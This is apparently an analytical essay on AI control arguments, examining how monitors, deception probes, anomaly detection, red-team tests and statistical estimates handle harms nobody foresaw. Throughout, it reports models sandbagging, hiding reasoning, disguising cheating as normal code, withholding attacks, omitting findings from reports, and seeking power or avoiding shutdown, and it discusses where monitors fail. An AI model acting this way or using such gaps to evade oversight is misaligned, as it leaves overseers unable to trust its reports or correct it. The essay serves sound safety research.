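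OpenAI also tested whether models could hide long reasoning. It gave them ordinary programming jobs and told them to secretly solve a difficult maths problem at the same time. The problems needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of work. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that read everything and looked for unrelated maths always detected the hidden work.

This is encouraging for novel harms in particular, because working out a dangerous design that nobody has thought of would presumably take a lot of reasoning, and models currently seem unable to do that much unseen. But the amount they can do unseen is growing. AISI measured how long a maths problem could take people before a model had to write out its reasoning to solve it. The limit was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra.

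A research system may also not need to do the dangerous thinking in secret. If its job is to study thousands of compounds, it can discover that one has a terrible side effect during its assigned work, while the monitor reads every step. Its only dishonest act is then to omit a sentence about the side effect from the final report. That takes hardly any reasoning, so it is much more like the sandbagging test, where monitoring failed, than the secret maths.

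### Probes on internal activity

A probe doesn't depend on the model writing its thoughts down. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the basic method. A developer collects labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, records the activations at one layer, and fits a logistic regression to them. The probe then computes

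P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w gives each of them a weight, and b is a constant. With two activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, the sum in the exponent is 1.5 and the probability is about 82%. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is still very cheap, which is why OpenAI's layered monitoring starts with probes.

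A probe trained to detect lies can fail if two things always occur together in its training examples. Suppose one activation rises when the model states something it treats as false, and another rises when the prompt tells it to lie. If every lie in the training set followed such an instruction, the developer cannot tell the two activations apart, and the probe may rely entirely on the second. It would then score perfectly in training but miss a lie the model told without being instructed to.

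### Do probes carry over to new kinds of deception?

Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen deceptive response than to a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

*Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about geography told by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, subjects absent from its training data. But each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies shared a template. The paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise this template instead of deception.

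In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on models of four sizes. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores fell sharply when the style of the text changed. After Kumar added varied styles to the training examples, the probes scored about 0.98 even on styles they had not seen. This suggests that the drop came from narrow training data, which a developer can fix.

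Detecting deception across different subject matter was harder. Kumar rejects the hypothesis that a model represents all deception along a single direction in its activations, which would let one probe work everywhere. A single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and probes trained in one domain failed to transfer to others. Kumar's result is probably a better guide to what a developer should expect than *Rift*, where the template may have helped a lot.

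A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 is nearly useless when auditors can read only 200 outputs. In the running example, suppose the harmful outputs are all deceptive, the others are all honest, and the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. The 200 outputs that auditors read would then include about 10 of the 20 harmful ones if the AUROC were 0.98, but only about one if it were 0.80.

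In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared a single general probe with probes matched to particular types of deception. The general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They therefore advise organisations to decide which threats they face and use matching probes. This makes sense for known threats, but a developer can't match a probe to an unforeseen type of deception, and is left with the general probe's smaller gain.

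Natarajan and colleagues also found that training probes on pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, taught them to detect an intention to deceive rather than any particular content. This can help with new harms, because a new harm need not involve a new sort of lie. A model that has discovered an unknown danger in a chemical can hide it with an ordinary lie, such as writing that the tests found nothing unusual. The probe then has to cope with an unfamiliar subject but not an unfamiliar danger, although Kumar's results show that an unfamiliar subject can itself be difficult for probes.

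The probes that companies use most openly have the narrower purpose of catching users who try to misuse a model. The newsletter issue *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes two such systems, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. Both use probes for a first check and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes screen for requests about weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, and Google DeepMind's screen for requests for help with cyberattacks. Neither system addresses a model that learns in training to avoid its probes.

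### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A probe needs examples of misbehaviour, but in 2022 Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed a method that needs only examples of good behaviour. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the method with the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) An AI model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The owner wants to know whether the model expects the diamond to stay in the vault or somebody to tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to.

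The method has four steps:

1. Collect a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appeared safe and really was.
2. Find a mechanistic explanation of the model's predictions in these cases, meaning an account of how its weights turn the inputs into a picture of a diamond that stays put.
3. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
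4. If it does not, flag the case.

The check looks for unusual processing of an input rather than unusual outputs, so a strange output can pass if the model produced it in the normal way, and an ordinary-looking output can fail if it did not. Christiano hoped the check would expose a model that behaves well during training only in order to survive, then starts giving false answers once it is in use. Those answers might look normal, but a different part of the model's reasoning would be determining them.

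In practice, several reasons may explain the trusted cases, and a few of those reasons may be bad. Christiano therefore chooses a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that could have happened for bad reasons. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might be the complete set of good ones. The method flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

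Suppose ε is 1% and the trusted cases break down as follows. The figures are invented.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Flagged in a new case? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% | No |
| A lock stops the thief | 29.2% | No |
| Somebody has tampered with the cameras | 0.5% | Yes |
| An ingenious new defence stops the thief | 0.3% | Yes |

Without the lock, the other reasons explain only 70.8% of cases, so every acceptable set includes it. The tampering can be left out, because the rest still explain 99.5%, but the same is true of the ingenious defence. Christiano himself warned that the method might treat a creative solution with as much suspicion as tampering.

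For a system meant to find creative solutions, flagging unusual reasoning or internal activity could produce too many flags, the same problem that makes flagging novel outputs impractical. The problem might be less severe here, since a strange new design can come from a familiar process of search and testing. Christiano argued that a model guarding a diamond could often carry out plans no human understood without being flagged, as long as the camera still showed the diamond as safe for the usual reason, that it was safe and in view.

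He also suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a clever defence works, both readings are normal because the diamond is there. If a thief tampers with both sensors, each reading is normal for a separate reason, and the only common cause is further back, in the thief's actions. A method that looked for the nearest common cause could accept the defence and still flag the tampering. ARC had mostly put this idea aside until it better understood how explanations would work.

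For a research system, the equivalent might be to test a new refrigerant in the laboratory and again in a working refrigerator. If it cools well in both, the common cause is that it really is a good refrigerant. These tests would not have exposed the harm from chlorofluorocarbons, which really did cool well, because nobody was measuring their effect on ozone.

A more basic obstacle is that ARC did not have an adequate definition of "explanation", and it thought there was a good chance nobody would be able to find explanations for a large model's behaviour.

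### Experiments with "quirky" models

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, tested simpler versions of the idea. They trained language models to answer questions as accurately as possible when the prompt began with the name Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. Bob's answers were sometimes right, so a detector could not identify them just by finding mistakes. The detector had to learn what the model's internal activity normally looked like when it answered as Alice, and flag cases where the model answered as Bob.

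Early results were strong, with an average AUROC of 0.95 in EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, and close to 0.99 for models that had learned the two behaviours well. However, *MAD research update 2* calls later results discouraging. On tasks other than arithmetic, detection was much worse with Llama 3.1 8B than with Mistral 7B, an older model of similar size, although the researchers had trained both the same way.

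The difference depended largely on the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, which was smaller in Llama. The image classifier whose features barely separated cats from dogs had a similar problem. A developer can measure this distance only with examples of both behaviours, so they cannot check in advance whether a model's activations separate an unforeseen kind of misbehaviour from its normal work.

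EleutherAI also tried methods that estimate how much each part of a model contributed to an output, which is closer to Christiano's proposal. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently did better than detectors that use only activations. Detection improved when the researchers tested a whole batch of cases together. But waiting for a batch, like waiting for repeated alarms, lets the first harmful output through.

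*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) continued this work on quirky models. Detectors did well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. The researchers had built the second behaviour into the models, so detecting it was probably easier than detecting one nobody knew about. The results are too uneven to support a safety case, but they don't show that Christiano's fuller method would fail if someone found a way to compute the explanations it needs.

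### Harm that nobody intended

Reasoning monitors and deception probes can reveal only what the model has some awareness of. A model may produce, by chance or after a long search, a dangerous compound that neither it nor its operator understands. Its reasoning would then describe the compound as promising, because the model believes it is, and a deception probe would find no deception. Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't strictly require awareness, but it would find nothing unusual if the model reached the compound the same way it reaches harmless ones. The agent in the earlier example that named its test file "scheming_test.py" also had nothing to hide.

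In the running example, suppose a monitor of the model's reasoning raises a false alarm on one harmless output in 10,000, or about 10 a day. If all 20 harmful outputs are deliberate and the model's reasoning states its intentions openly, the monitor might flag 18 of them. If the model conceals its intentions as well as Astra concealed its sandbagging, the monitor flags about two. If the model produced all 20 by accident, the monitor flags them at the same rate as harmless outputs, or about one every 500 days.

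Asking the model to report on itself has the same limit. Mitra's *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It* describes a method that trained a model to confess to misbehaviour. The model confessed about 74% of the time, but the method failed when the model didn't detect its own misbehaviour. Mitra thinks probes can catch these cases. They may help when a model answers confidently but its activations reflect uncertainty. But if the model has no information about a compound's effect on the ozone layer, a probe can't find any in its activations.

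A control argument concerns a system that is trying to cause harm, so it does not strictly have to cover accidents. Reading the model's reasoning therefore suits the argument fairly well, even for harms nobody has imagined. But such a system also has a reason to hide its reasoning. The developer still has to deal with accidents somewhere in the safety case, and they may be a large part of the risk for a system that explores unfamiliar science.

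A system that causes harm by accident isn't choosing outputs to exploit the monitor's gaps. Suppose an output monitor fails to recognise 5% of the possible designs that cause a certain kind of harm. If a system produces harmful designs by chance, the monitor will miss about one in 20 of them, whereas a system that knows the monitor's weakness can produce one it misses every time. Accidental harms also aren't timed to avoid tests, so the tests should be more representative of real use.

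The developer can lose this advantage without noticing. A search program that makes small changes to each rejected design and resubmits it until the monitor accepts it is searching for the monitor's gaps, even if nobody intends it to. If each version of a harmful design independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes within 45 attempts. Bowkis and colleagues warned that training can have a similar effect when people reward work that looks right to them.

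The boundary between deliberate and accidental harm is also less clear than these examples suggest. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its cheating as a normal way to organise the code, while Sol more openly described getting around a rule. OpenAI thinks Astra's behaviour is consistent with motivated reasoning, in which the model reasons its way to a convenient view, and is not necessarily deliberate concealment. A monitor looking for an intention to do wrong may find none if the model has concluded that its work is fine.

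## Can red-team tests bound the harms that no tester thought of?

A red-team test measures how often a monitor catches the kinds of harm that the team thought of. The share of all harmful outputs that the monitor catches also depends on how many are of kinds the team didn't foresee, and on how often the monitor catches those.

Let q be the share of harmful outputs that belong to unforeseen kinds. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of the tested kinds and 30% of the unforeseen ones. (The 30% comes from Yang and colleagues' trained monitor, which missed 70% of specification gaming.) Then

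overall recall = 0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q.

The table applies this to the research system in the running example, which produces 20 harmful outputs a day.

| Share of harmful outputs that belong to unforeseen kinds | Overall recall | Harmful outputs missed a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1 |
| A tenth | 88.5% | 2.3 |
| Half | 62.5% | 7.5 |
| All | 30% | 14 |

The test measures only the monitor's 95% recall on the kinds of harmful output that testers foresaw. Even if the developer knew that a tenth of harmful outputs were of unforeseen kinds, but didn't know how many of those were caught, the monitor's overall recall could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%. If the monitor caught 30% of unforeseen outputs, they would account for half of everything it missed once they made up one in 15 harmful outputs.

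If the system causes harm by accident, q is fairly stable, and someone could try to estimate it. If the system chooses its outputs, it also chooses q. If it had worked out which kinds the monitor misses, it would produce only those, and recall would be 30%. A control argument assumes that the system uses the best strategy it has, so the last row is the relevant one unless the developer can show that the system doesn't know where the monitor is weak.

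### Why more attempts may not lead to a catch

A monitor with 30% recall on unforeseen kinds of harmful output could be good enough for harms that build up slowly over many outputs, if the first catch ends the deployment. Suppose the system produces ten such outputs, and the monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each. The chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%.

But the monitor could also have the same 30% catch rate if it always caught 30% of the unforeseen kinds of harmful output and never caught the rest. If all ten outputs are of one kind, the chance of catching at least one is then still 30%, and it would be 30% even after a thousand outputs.

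In general, if the monitor's recall on one kind of output is r, its chance of catching at least one of ten such outputs is 1 − (1 − r)^10. The developer needs to average this chance over all the kinds that might occur. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of outputs from a third of the kinds and 15% from the others. Its average recall is again 30%, but its chance of at least one catch in ten is about 87%. Repetition therefore helps considerably if the monitor has some chance of catching every kind, but it doesn't help with kinds the monitor can never catch.

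Real monitors probably lie between these extremes. For example, Yang and colleagues' monitor for insecure code also caught a little specification gaming. A system acting to avoid detection would search for a kind of harm that the monitor almost never catches and produce only that kind.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose the red team produces n harmful outputs and the monitor catches them all. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of catching all n is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three.

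After 300 trials with no misses, the developer can therefore claim a miss rate below 1%, and after 3,000, a rate below 0.1%. The bound is less useful for stricter targets. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative target of one catastrophe in ten million years, which would take 30 million years of use without a catastrophe to establish from experience alone.

The rule also applies only to independent trials. If the 300 outputs consist of 15 examples each of 20 kinds, and the monitor either recognises a kind or doesn't, the test has only 20 independent trials. The upper bound on the share of kinds that the monitor misses is then about 14%, not 1%. Even the 14% bound assumes that the testers drew the 20 kinds at random from all the kinds that might occur.

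In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the classic case against relying on tests to show that software will almost never fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates as equally plausible at the start. The chance of m further hours without a failure is then n/(n + m), which is one half when m = n and only 9% when m = 10n.

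Catastrophic failures of an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running. Airliners are nevertheless very safe, because engineers also know how they work. If engineers examine the design closely and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, then n hours without a failure justify expecting another 10n without one. The manufacturer can then start with a small fleet and use each year's experience to support the next.

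AI developers would struggle to do the same, starting with limited use of a research system and expanding as the clean record grew. The tenfold gain comes from an understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible to obtain at present for systems based on machine learning, including the monitor if it is a language model. They also warn that the method depends on the future being like the past, and that assumption fits poorly with a system that people value for doing new things.

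Even for ordinary software, a statistical test is valid only if testers choose cases at random from the situations the system will meet, in the proportions it will meet them, and can correctly judge whether each case was a success. A red-team test of a research system will normally fail the first condition. It will also fail the second whenever the scorer records a harmful output as harmless.

### Estimating how much nobody has seen

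The rule of three does not measure how many kinds are missing from a test, but a method from wartime codebreaking can estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case belongs to a kind not yet seen. The method came from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on cryptography, according to Skorski (2021) in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*. If p_s is the probability of kind s, the missing mass is the sum of p_s over every kind that has not appeared in the sample.

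One can't add up the probabilities of unknown kinds directly. As *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) explains, the Good–Turing estimate uses the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

estimated missing mass = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases).

Suppose a developer has a random sample of 1,000 harmful outputs, and 30 kinds appear only once. The estimate is 30/1,000, or 3%.

This works because an output picked at random from the 1,000 has a 3% chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new to someone who had seen only the other 999. The next output comes from the same source as the 1,000, so it should also have about a 3% chance of being new.

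This is almost the number missing from the mixture calculation. If 3% of harmful outputs belong to unforeseen kinds, and the monitor catches 95% of the tested kinds and 30% of the others, its overall recall is about 93%. A developer who had such a sample would need only a small correction for unforeseen kinds.

The sample is hard to get. Outputs that the monitor caught are unsuitable because they leave out the kinds it misses. Auditors could read outputs at random instead, but at one harmful output every 25 days, they would need about 68 years to find 1,000. They would also miss any harm they didn't recognise.

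The estimate also depends on what counts as one kind. If the developer treats all insecure code as one kind, and groups other harms as broadly, there may be no kind with only one example, which makes the estimate zero. If every distinct flaw counts as its own kind, nearly every output may be the only one of its kind, and the estimate approaches 100%. It would make sense to group outputs that the monitor is about equally likely to catch, but a developer who could do that would already know a lot about where the monitor fails.

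*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible source of data. For any method, there is a source on which it fails at ever larger sample sizes. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof guarantees only an error of at least 0.01% of the true value, with a probability of at least 0.01%, though nobody tried to find the largest figures for which it holds. A developer also cares more about the absolute error. Mistaking a missing mass of one in a million for two in a million is a 100% error, but would hardly affect overall recall.

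### Bugs as undiscovered species

Software testers have used these estimates for several years. They often work with a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to try to expose faults. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares a fuzzer's progress to an ecologist's survey of insects in a rainforest. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program corresponds to the insect's species. If new species keep turning up, the survey is far from complete.

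Böhme's main hypothesis is that we can learn about undiscovered species from the rare ones already found. He tested it by running AFL, a popular fuzzer, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. His estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as testing continued.

If a test has exposed no errors, the first error will be something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, state the relationship as

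chance of a new bug ≤ chance of anything new.

Counting kinds of output looks very promising for harms that nobody can recognise. A developer might be able to count the kinds without knowing which are harmful, just as a computer can count the paths through a program without knowing which contain bugs. The chance that the next output is of a new kind would then be an upper bound on the chance that it is of a new and harmful kind.

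For a research system, the limit is too high to be useful. Suppose that 500 of a day's 100,000 outputs are the only ones of their kind. The chance that the next output is of a new kind is then about 0.5%, but only 0.02% of outputs are harmful. The limit on new kinds of harmful output is therefore 25 times the rate of harmful outputs of all kinds. It would start to reassure the developer if there were only one or two one-of-a-kind outputs a day, but a system like that would produce little that was new.

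The bound can also fail if the harm occurs in a familiar kind of output. Lee and Böhme count each bug as a separate kind, so a new bug is always a new kind. But when nobody has found a bug, the tester can count only the paths. Code with a hidden flaw may look like thousands of earlier programs, and a count based on appearance would record nothing new.

Lee and Böhme show that the simple estimate can be unstable. In an invented example, the 100th run of a program enters a long section of code for the first time. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They recommend counting the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's typical error was one-fifth that of the simple estimate. A developer who counts the features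 of harmful outputs, rather than the outputs themselves, could make the same mistake.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A small test can miss rare failures as well as whole kinds of harm. A model may have a tiny chance of doing something harmful each time it receives a certain request, and that chance matters once it has received millions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

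The elicitation probability of a request is the chance that the model shows a given behaviour in response. It is more informative than a single answer, which shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. A request that failed to produce the behaviour may have had a 1% chance of producing it, or a one-in-a-billion chance.

Next they look at the requests with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. They find that −log Q(n) shrinks roughly as a power of n, so its plot on log-log axes is close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

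Suppose that −log Q(n) is 8 for the top request in 100 (a probability of about 0.03%) and 4 for the top request in 1,000 (about 1.8%). If each tenfold increase in requests halves −log Q(n), the top request in 10,000 has a probability of about 14%, and the top request in 100,000 about 37%. A developer who saw nothing alarming in 1,000 requests would expect serious trouble in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 AI-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the true value, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

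Jones and colleagues also studied whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy its weights elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that most need a forecast, where no instructions in the small test had pushed that probability above one half, the error rose to 0.14. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

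A forecast within a factor of ten is rough, but far better than concluding that the risk is zero because a test found no problems. A developer could use the method to estimate how often a research system will try to reach the internet over a year. The method extrapolates from a few requests to many, but only for a behaviour that the researchers defined beforehand, with a rule for deciding whether an output shows it. They cannot write such a rule for a harm that nobody has thought of, so the method cannot estimate how often that harm will occur.

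### When the test is not a sample of use

All these methods assume that test cases come from the same distribution as cases in real use. Jones and colleagues state this explicitly and leave changes between testing and use for later work. In the Good–Turing estimate, this assumption allowed us to treat the next output like one of the thousand already collected.

A system that seeks novelty breaks the assumption by changing what it produces. Suppose the 1,000 harmful outputs came from a month in which the research system designed enzymes. The estimate of 3% may be accurate for enzymes. If the system then switches to plastics because they look more promising, every harmful output in the next month could be of a new kind.

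Fuzzing provides direct evidence of this effect, because many fuzzers build on their earlier discoveries. When an input reaches a new part of the program, the fuzzer varies it to go further. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz find in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the chance of discovering a particular error therefore increases over time. Estimates that assume a fixed distribution "systematically and substantially" understate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing a program that needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer. These findings are much less encouraging than Böhme's first results with AFL.

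Böhme and colleagues offer new estimates that allow for this bias in fuzzing. But they know how a fuzzer chooses its next input, and nobody has a comparable account of how an AI system decides which research idea to pursue.

A red team breaks the assumption too, because it decides which harms to produce and how many of each. Suppose it plants 1,000 harmful outputs, 50 of each of 20 kinds. No kind appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. If it instead plants one output of each of 1,000 kinds, the estimate rises to 100%, even though the test is more thorough. Both estimates are determined by the red team's choices and don't measure the system.

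Developers can reduce the first problem by measuring again while the system is in use. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts this way, which would make the forecasts less vulnerable to changes in the requests. This should work for gradual changes in a behaviour the developer is already measuring. It doesn't help with a system that behaves well until it detects an opportunity to misbehave, since all the measurements come from before its behaviour changed.

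### Can a red team search for the worst case instead?

Defenders of control arguments can reasonably reply that a red team is looking for the worst thing the system could do, not drawing a sample of its behaviour. If the team finds that, it doesn't need to know how often the system would do it.

Suppose the red team tries every attack it can devise, and the monitor catches at least 80% of outputs in even the most successful one. If the team is as good as the system at finding weaknesses, the system can't expect to get more than 20% of its harmful outputs past the monitor, whatever mixture of kinds it chooses. This limit doesn't depend on the unknown share q, and it still holds if the system changes its research topic, as long as the team's search covered the new topic.

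This reply is logically sound, but it requires a very good search instead of a representative sample. Jones and colleagues note that testers may search in the wrong place, for example by varying the wording of requests when the weakness lies elsewhere, or may find a good attack but miss the best one.

A red team has to know when an attack has succeeded, because it improves its attacks by building on those that cause harm and get past the monitor. Suppose a red-team model proposes 1,000 outputs and 50 get past the monitor. The scorer judges ten of the 50 to be harmful. Another five are harmful in a way that nobody present recognises, so the scorer groups them with the 35 harmless ones. In the next round, the team builds on the ten and discards the other 40, including the five harmful outputs it missed.

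The search therefore moves away from the harms it most needs to find, those that neither the scorer nor the monitor recognises, however inventive the team is. More rounds would make it better at producing harms that only the scorer recognises, which is valuable, but it would still miss the harms that neither recognises.

How serious this is depends on why the harm is hard to recognise. When a known harm comes about by a new route, the scorer can usually still check the result. For example, the scorer can check whether data leaked even if nobody had seen the method before. I think the reply succeeds for these harms, provided the team is as capable as the system.

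For harms that depend on knowledge the scorer lacks, the defender can add that a system must understand a harm to choose it deliberately. A red-team model with the same abilities would understand it too and could explain it to the scorer, who wouldn't have to think of the danger independently. If the explanation was that an enzyme would release a poison under certain conditions, the scorer could have a laboratory create those conditions and look for the poison.

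Using a model as the red team works only if it reports the strongest attacks it can find. A model as capable as the untrusted system is probably untrusted too, perhaps because it is a copy of that system. It could withhold its most dangerous attack and report the second most dangerous instead. The developer might not notice, as OpenAI's monitor missed most of GPT-6 Astra's sandbagging. An older, more trustworthy model would be less likely to withhold attacks, but also less likely to be as inventive as the untrusted system.

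A harm that even the system doesn't understand can only happen by accident. The safety case still has to cover accidents, and for these it matters how often the harm occurs. To estimate that, the developer again needs a representative sample and a scorer who can recognise the harm.

### Unknown unknowns as a reason for doubt

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of an argument a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater gives reason to doubt the evidence for the claim, and an undercutting defeater gives reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

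Unforeseen kinds of harm mostly undercut a control argument, meaning that they weaken the inference from the test results to the safety claim. The monitor may have caught 95% of the red team's harmful outputs, but it might not catch 95% of the system's. If the scorer recorded some harmful outputs as harmless, the 95% figure is itself wrong, so the evidence is undermined too. A rebutting defeater would be an actual harmful output that got past the monitor, and nobody can produce one of a kind that nobody recognises. A safety case could therefore have a serious flaw without anyone finding the most persuasive sort of evidence against it.

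Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. Developers first build the case for safety, then they and outside challengers search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong. The developers must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept the remaining doubt after assessing the risk. Until then, the claim that the defeater challenges counts as unsupported, along with any claims that depend on it.

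Outside reviewers can turn some unknown harms into known ones. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review of a missile defence system that found the system might launch a missile by accident. Someone involved credited the reviewers' different attitude, since they weren't inclined to confirm that the system was safe. This supports using inventive red teams, although everybody recognises an accidental launch as a harm once they hear of it.

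For harms that still escape notice, Barrett and colleagues include an entry for "unknown unknowns" in their checklist, which covers whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable. They suggest stating the limits of the evidence and planning how to monitor unforeseen risks.

They recognise that this is circular. Their example is the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Nobody can test the system's ability to carry out attacks that nobody understands, so an earlier safety case template proposed watching for new attacks once the system was in use. But one can't be confident that monitoring will detect an unknown kind of attack. The method requires someone to assess the remaining doubt by estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, which nobody can do convincingly for a harm they can't describe.

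The reasoning is even more circular in a control argument. In the cyberattack example, the safety case rests on the system's lack of ability, and monitoring fills a gap in that case. A control argument already rests on monitoring, so monitoring is being proposed as the remedy for doubts about the monitor. A different monitor might help, but only if it fails on different kinds of harmful output. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on the ability to withstand and recover from surprises.

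### Can the developer put a number on the doubt?

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. They took a small part of one, with seven components that all had to be true. If the components are independent and equally certain, each needs a probability of 0.95^(1/7), or 99.3%, for that part to reach 95%. They doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in claims about uncertain future events.

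By the same calculation, each of the control argument's four premises would need a probability of about 98.7%. If the possibility of unforeseen kinds of harm reduced confidence in the ranking premise to 80%, and the other three stayed at 98.7%, the probability that all four hold would fall to about 77%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the two premises may exaggerate the loss of confidence. If the same doubt reduces confidence in both the ranking and the red team to 80%, multiplying gives 64%, but if both premises would fail together for the same reason, the probability that both are true is still 80%. The calculation can also understate the loss, because it takes the 80% as given and nobody has a good way to obtain that figure.

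One way to estimate the risk of harms that testers missed is to ask a panel of simulated experts. Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini play experts from different fields and revise their estimates over several rounds. The panel gave a 71% chance that cyber risks would develop faster than monitoring could follow. The answers varied little when the researchers repeated the procedure, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The panel's estimate for a harm nobody knows about would mainly reflect how worried the panel was.

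Safety engineers are sceptical of such numbers. In a survey that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the totals to compare versions of an argument rather than treating them as real probabilities. That seems the right use here. The calculation can show that doubt about unforeseen kinds of harm matters more than a small improvement in tested recall, but not how safe the system is.

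### What evidence about the design could add

Feakins and colleagues objected that AI safety cases rely too much on finding nothing wrong with a finished model. They want developers to begin by identifying hazards and then reduce them throughout the system's life. They also want developers to log each hazard and what was done about it, from the choice of training data to the system's retirement. Without this, they fear, AI safety cases could become "paper safety", in which a document is used merely to approve a decision already made.

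Reliability calculations support much of their objection. A clean test record alone justifies expecting about as much trouble-free use as the tests covered. Adding good reasons to trust the design can justify expecting ten times as much. For example, developers who removed information about dangerous pathogens from the training data would have reason to expect fewer biological harms of every kind, including kinds that no tester had imagined.

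But their method also starts from a list of hazards. In their worked example, the claim that an AI system won't lead to catastrophe rests on controlling two hazardous events: the model deceiving its developers, and the model helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They offer this only as an illustration, and a full safety case would have a longer list, but a hazard that nobody identified would be missing from both the list and the log.

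Feakins and colleagues accept that some risk always remains, and would have a named person or organisation decide whether to tolerate it. They give the example of a nuclear plant, where there is always some chance of a radioactive spill. The plant's operator knows what a spill is, roughly how often spills happen and how much damage one would do. Someone who accepts the risk of unforeseen harms from a research system knows none of these things about those harms, so they are deciding to go ahead without an estimate of the risk.

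## What would a control evaluation have to measure instead?

A developer can measure how well a monitor detects harms it was not prepared for, how fast its performance declines as the AI system changes, and how long people take to recognise a new kind of harmful output. The developer would learn much more about unforeseen harms from these measurements than from the monitor's recall on familiar attacks, although no test can estimate the risk from a harm that nobody can describe.

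### Leaving whole kinds of harm out

The most direct change is to prepare the monitor for some kinds of harm and test it on others. The developer removes one kind of harm from the monitor's training examples, its instructions, and the cases used to set its threshold. The red team then produces harmful outputs of that kind, and the developer measures the monitor's recall on them at the threshold it would have in real use, which in the running example means flagging no more than 0.2% of outputs. Repeating this for each kind shows how well the monitor would have caught it if nobody had foreseen it.

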